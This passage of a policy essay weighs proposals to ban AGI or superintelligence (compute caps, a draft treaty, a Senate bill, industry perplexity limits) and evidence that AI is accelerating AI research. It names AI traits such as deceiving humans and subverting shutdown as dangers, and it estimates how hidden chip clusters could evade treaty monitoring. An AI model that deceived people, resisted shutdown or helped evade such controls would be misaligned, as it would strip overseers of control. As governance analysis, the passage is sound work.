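Sienicki and Sienicki add that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over important decisions and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions is not enough, because people routinely do so and can usually change the arrangement. Narrow systems could help erode people's influence by automating jobs, weakening public debate and making society harder to understand. They would be much less likely to make the loss permanent, because people could still withhold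 labour that society needed. General-purpose systems just below AGI could take away much of that bargaining power. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe from slow harm if the world keeps only narrow AI, but much less so if it bans AGI and automates almost everything else.

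## What proposed bans would cover, and whether they would hold

How dangerous a world without AGI would be depends on which AI its laws prohibit. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ considerably on what to prohibit. They are a practical test of premise 2, that people can tell AGI apart from other AI well enough to leave it unbuilt, and of premise 5, that the refusal to build it lasts.

### Caps on computation

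Governments can measure computation before anyone knows what a new model can do, and training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Aguirre would therefore cap the computation for training a model at 10^27 operations and for running it at 10^20 operations per second. If a chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, the cap on running would let one system use up to about 100,000 chips.

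The training cap would allow models about ten times larger than the largest of early 2025, and some of those might be AGI. Aguirre relies on licences and strict liability to stop them. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, even if its system does a hundred times that much damage. And if the system ended civilisation, nobody would be left to sue. Liability should therefore deter developers from risking ordinary accidents much better than it deters them from taking a small chance of ending civilisation.

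The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could train smaller models freely. Two open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train their equals from scratch by the same methods. People could keep using existing models.

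The treaty is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence very quickly. They set the limit on computation low because nobody knows how much makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

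To enforce the limit, governments would use sales records, electricity data, inspections and intelligence work to look for existing chips, and would track new ones as they left the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA model, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only a week to perform 10^22. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would find it much harder to train a prohibited model.

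The treaty would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and into anything that would make cheating easier to hide. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can have an idea without buying equipment. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Banning a field of research outright would also seriously restrict scientific freedom, though Scher and colleagues want to keep the ban narrow.

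They admit that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in the US Senate, S. 5493, defines its target by what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out was the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one:

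- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or people could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The word "match" means the Act would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, since many people use "AGI" to mean an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Press reports describe the target as AI that exceeds human ability, which makes the bill sound narrower than it does in the sponsors' summary.

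The Act goes further by banning any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill has six of these:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to give "uplift", or significant help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
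- the capacity to modify its own functions
- probably, the ability to subvert a shutdown command, which the sponsors name among the abilities they want to ban.

A narrow system could have any of these traits. The drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules could do almost nothing else, but a court might decide that it helps people design chemical weapons. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, and a court would have to decide whether the Act covers that too. The Act therefore covers some dangers that a ban on AGI would miss, but it might also prohibit narrow systems that most supporters of such a ban want to keep.

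The bill might also prohibit the leading general-purpose models. Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen notes that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities and bars anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying a system that has either. People could dispute whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in that way. Schlangen also complains that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, never defines recursive self-improvement, and bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

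Schlangen is right about the Act's reach, if the sponsors' description of current models is accurate. The complaint about punishing people before any harm occurs is weaker. Governments outlaw homemade nuclear bombs before anyone detonates one, and the sponsors compare the maximum penalty of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for developing nuclear weapons unlawfully. However, people know roughly what a nuclear bomb is, while a developer may not discover that a model can deceive people or hack until after training it, so how courts would interpret "reckless" is important.

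The sponsors base their case largely on what AI companies have already said and done. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also quotes promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards. On this view, the Act would hold the companies to their own commitments. Casar argues in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. He adds that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

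The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies support it, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

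### Limits that AI companies would agree on

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would give up superintelligence if the alternative was to surrender human control.

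This proposal assumes that AI will exceed human ability, and it is meant to control how quickly that happens, not to prevent AGI. If the safeguards were good enough each time, the companies would eventually build superintelligence.

The suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next in a text of N words, then

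perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to calculate, which is an advantage over asking whether something is an AGI.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

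Kaplan's objections seem strong. Practice at fixing software can make a model a much better programmer without improving its predictions of the next word in a novel. Reinforcement learning is also one of the methods that Bengio and colleagues blame for giving AI unwanted goals, so the limit might lead developers to use more dangerous training. And connecting a model to a computer and leaving it to work for a week does not change its perplexity, even if the result is an AGI by Aguirre's definition.

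### Which dangers each proposal covers

The table gives rough judgments of how much each proposal would reduce five dangers if people obeyed the rules. These judgments are inferences from the proposals, not claims their supporters make.

| Danger | Aguirre's caps and liability | Draft treaty | The Act | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Mostly, through licences for autonomous general systems | Mostly, by stopping larger models | Mostly, by banning key abilities, but only in the US | Partly, if the safeguards work |
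| Composites | Partly, because liability can cover the whole system | Partly, because people can still connect existing models | Mostly, if one system can easily become general | Hardly, because perplexity ignores connections |
| Biological misuse | Partly, through limits on public release | Partly, because small biological models stay legal | Mostly, by banning help with weapons | Partly, if safeguards cover misuse |
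| War | Hardly, because narrow weapons stay legal | Partly, by easing one arms race | Hardly, because drones and warning systems stay legal | Hardly, because only companies take part |
| Slow erosion | Partly, by keeping some work for people | Partly, by freezing most progress | Partly, because AI has to stay below human level | Hardly, because AI may replace people |

The proposals cover loss of control best because three of them were designed around it. The treaty's main gap is that it would leave existing models in use. When Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that later advances could weaken it. A treaty that froze AI at the level of late 2026 would leave much more capable agents in use than one adopted a year earlier.

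The Act deals best with composites, because it covers a system that people could easily turn into a superintelligence. A company could not avoid the ban by selling a very capable model without the short program that makes it an agent. The owners of a network of agents from many companies would be harder to prosecute, since each could say its own agent was limited.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its biological danger. AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 operations to train, which is one-fiftieth of the level at which the treaty would require approval. A model that designed dangerous proteins would also be legal if it were trained with the same amount of computation. The Act targets the harmful ability itself, so it would do better here if testers could detect that ability.

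The treaty might reduce the risk of war, because a country that did not fear a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to attack first. But the coalition would disrupt forbidden projects if it had to, and a government might see that as an act of war. None of the proposals would stop countries from using narrow AI to track submarines or control drones.

A freeze would at least stop the products behind slow erosion from improving much, which would give people more time to adapt. But companies could still keep finding new uses for existing models for many years.

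### Cheaper training, secret projects and withdrawals

More efficient training methods would weaken the treaty's cap as well as Aguirre's. At the rate he cites for image recognition, a 2.5-fold improvement each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the treaty began would need only 10^24 five years later, and so would become legal.

Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but at that rate it would have to fall to 10^22 operations after five years and 10^20 after ten. One H100 could perform 10^20 operations in just over a day. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips instead of large data centres, which would be much more expensive and intrusive.

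The treaty's limits on research are meant to prevent this. If they reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 2.5 to 1.25, the same hundredfold gain would take about 20 years instead of five. Whether the treaty lasts for decades may therefore depend more on its research rules than on its chip rules, even though the research rules are harder to check. Aguirre's caps have no such protection, though his licences would still apply to a dangerous system that used little computation.

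A secret project that could hide enough chips would not have to wait for cheaper training. At 2025 prices, 1,600 H100s would cost about $50 million and could perform 10^24 operations in a week. Many governments and companies could afford that, but they would also need somewhere to put the chips, a lot of electricity and people who would keep quiet. Training a model with 10^27 operations, a thousand times as many, would take the same chips about 20 years. A small violation of the treaty would thus be much easier to hide than one that reached the frontier.

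Better technology for checking compliance would help. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, recommends building prototypes, test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. These proposals are sensible, but until the technology exists, the treaty would need inspectors with regular physical access to the chips, which neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome.

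A country could also leave openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. If both joined a treaty that would end if either withdrew, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, the treaty would have about a 45 per cent chance of collapsing within 30 years. A new president or a war over Taiwan could make the yearly chance much higher. In September 2026 Donald Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

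### AI that speeds up AI research

Even a system that nobody considers an AGI could help people build one. The best public evidence of how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computation and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in training computation did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the effects simply add up, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old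 pace without AI's help, instead of twice.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentions only the doubling in its opening sentence, but the estimate is quite uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and AI tends to do better on these than on work that depends on judgement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could help its competitors, which is plausible, but the deletions leave outsiders unable to check the reasoning.

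*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. This is weaker evidence than showing that none exists, especially over several years, but it means nobody should count on research slowing down by itself.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the finding is more important than it first appears. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument goes as follows:

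1. AI gets better through more training computation and through better algorithms. If computation grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computation).
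3. With the same computation for experiments, researchers would therefore need to do the square of two to three times as much work, or about four to nine times as much.
4. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By now, the help from AI may have to be worth about ten times the original labour.

Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people can easily misjudge their own productivity, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two-thirds, step 3 would give only about three to five times as much work.

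Cotra also describes how the same trend could accelerate, with AI speeding up research and so producing better AI sooner, which speeds up research again. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is a reason for concern, but it is not a reliable forecast because it assumes that progress on measurable tasks carries over to everything else and that shortages of computation do not slow progress.

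In a document for investors, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an earlier warning threshold. So fast progress is not itself a catastrophe, but it can shorten the time people have to respond to the next danger.

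This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban only AGI. If Anthropic's current models fall short of AGI, the ban would allow them, and the company could use them to get very close to AGI without breaking the ban. Anyone who later broke it would have much less work left to do. The Act's trait on AI research would prevent this by banning the models themselves, while the treaty would leave existing models available but prohibit using them for dangerous research.

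AI systems that can do research would also make secret projects harder to detect. A project that once needed hundreds of scientists might need only a few dozen, so fewer people could report it. But the project would still need computation for experiments. Suppose AI gave it ten times the usual labour, but it had only a hundredth of the usual computation. On Cotra's simple model, it would discover better algorithms at √(10 × 0.01), or about a third, of the usual rate. Limits on chips would therefore still slow it down considerably, even if the limits on research failed completely.

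### What people would lose without AGI's help

Critics can argue that refusing to build AGI is itself dangerous, because AGI might prevent a pandemic or stop an attack that people could not. A death from a virus that AGI would have cured is as great a loss as a death caused by AGI. Under the treaty, people could go without that protection for decades.

How much this matters depends on how large the other dangers are and how much AGI would reduce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AGI is 0.5 per cent each year, and that a safe AGI would halve it. Waiting 20 years would then add about 5 percentage points to the chance of such a catastrophe. Waiting would still be slightly better if researchers used those years to reduce the chance of an AGI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but worse if they reduced it only to 7 per cent.

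If other tools could provide four-fifths of the protection AGI would, waiting 20 years would add only about 1 percentage point and would be clearly better in both cases. So the critics' argument depends heavily on whether AGI can do something important that specialised tools cannot.

The tools look fairly good against pandemics. Protein models can help design vaccines, and simpler programs can search sewage samples for unfamiliar genetic sequences. Masks, clean air and spare vaccine factories need no AI. An AGI might find a treatment that nobody else would, or coordinate a response much faster than a health ministry, but the physical delays would remain.

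Narrow tools are a less convincing substitute in defending against hacking, because defenders, like attackers, mostly use general-purpose AI. The treaty would let defenders keep the models they had but not train much better ones. The Act, if read literally, might ban even their existing models, because a model that can find a way into a computer for its owner can usually find one for a thief. The sponsors could reduce this problem by letting approved security teams keep such models, but dangerous systems would then still exist.

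The critics' argument is strongest if a ban fails. A secret project might then use an AGI to design weapons while everyone who had obeyed the ban had only weaker AI for defence. That is a good reason to invest heavily in detecting violations and in building defences before and during a ban. It is a weaker reason to build AGI first, because an AGI could be relied on for protection only if people could control it, and the case for waiting starts from the claim that nobody knows how to do that.

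Critics also tend to compare a ban with an AGI that works safely and helps the right people. Criminals and hostile governments would have access to some of the same help, as they did with hacking in 2026. Most of the disasters that AGI might prevent would leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas an AGI that escaped human control might not. If avoiding existential catastrophe matters most, a ban could be worthwhile even if it made recoverable disasters somewhat more likely. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, many of whom might die waiting for better medicine, could reasonably oppose a ban.
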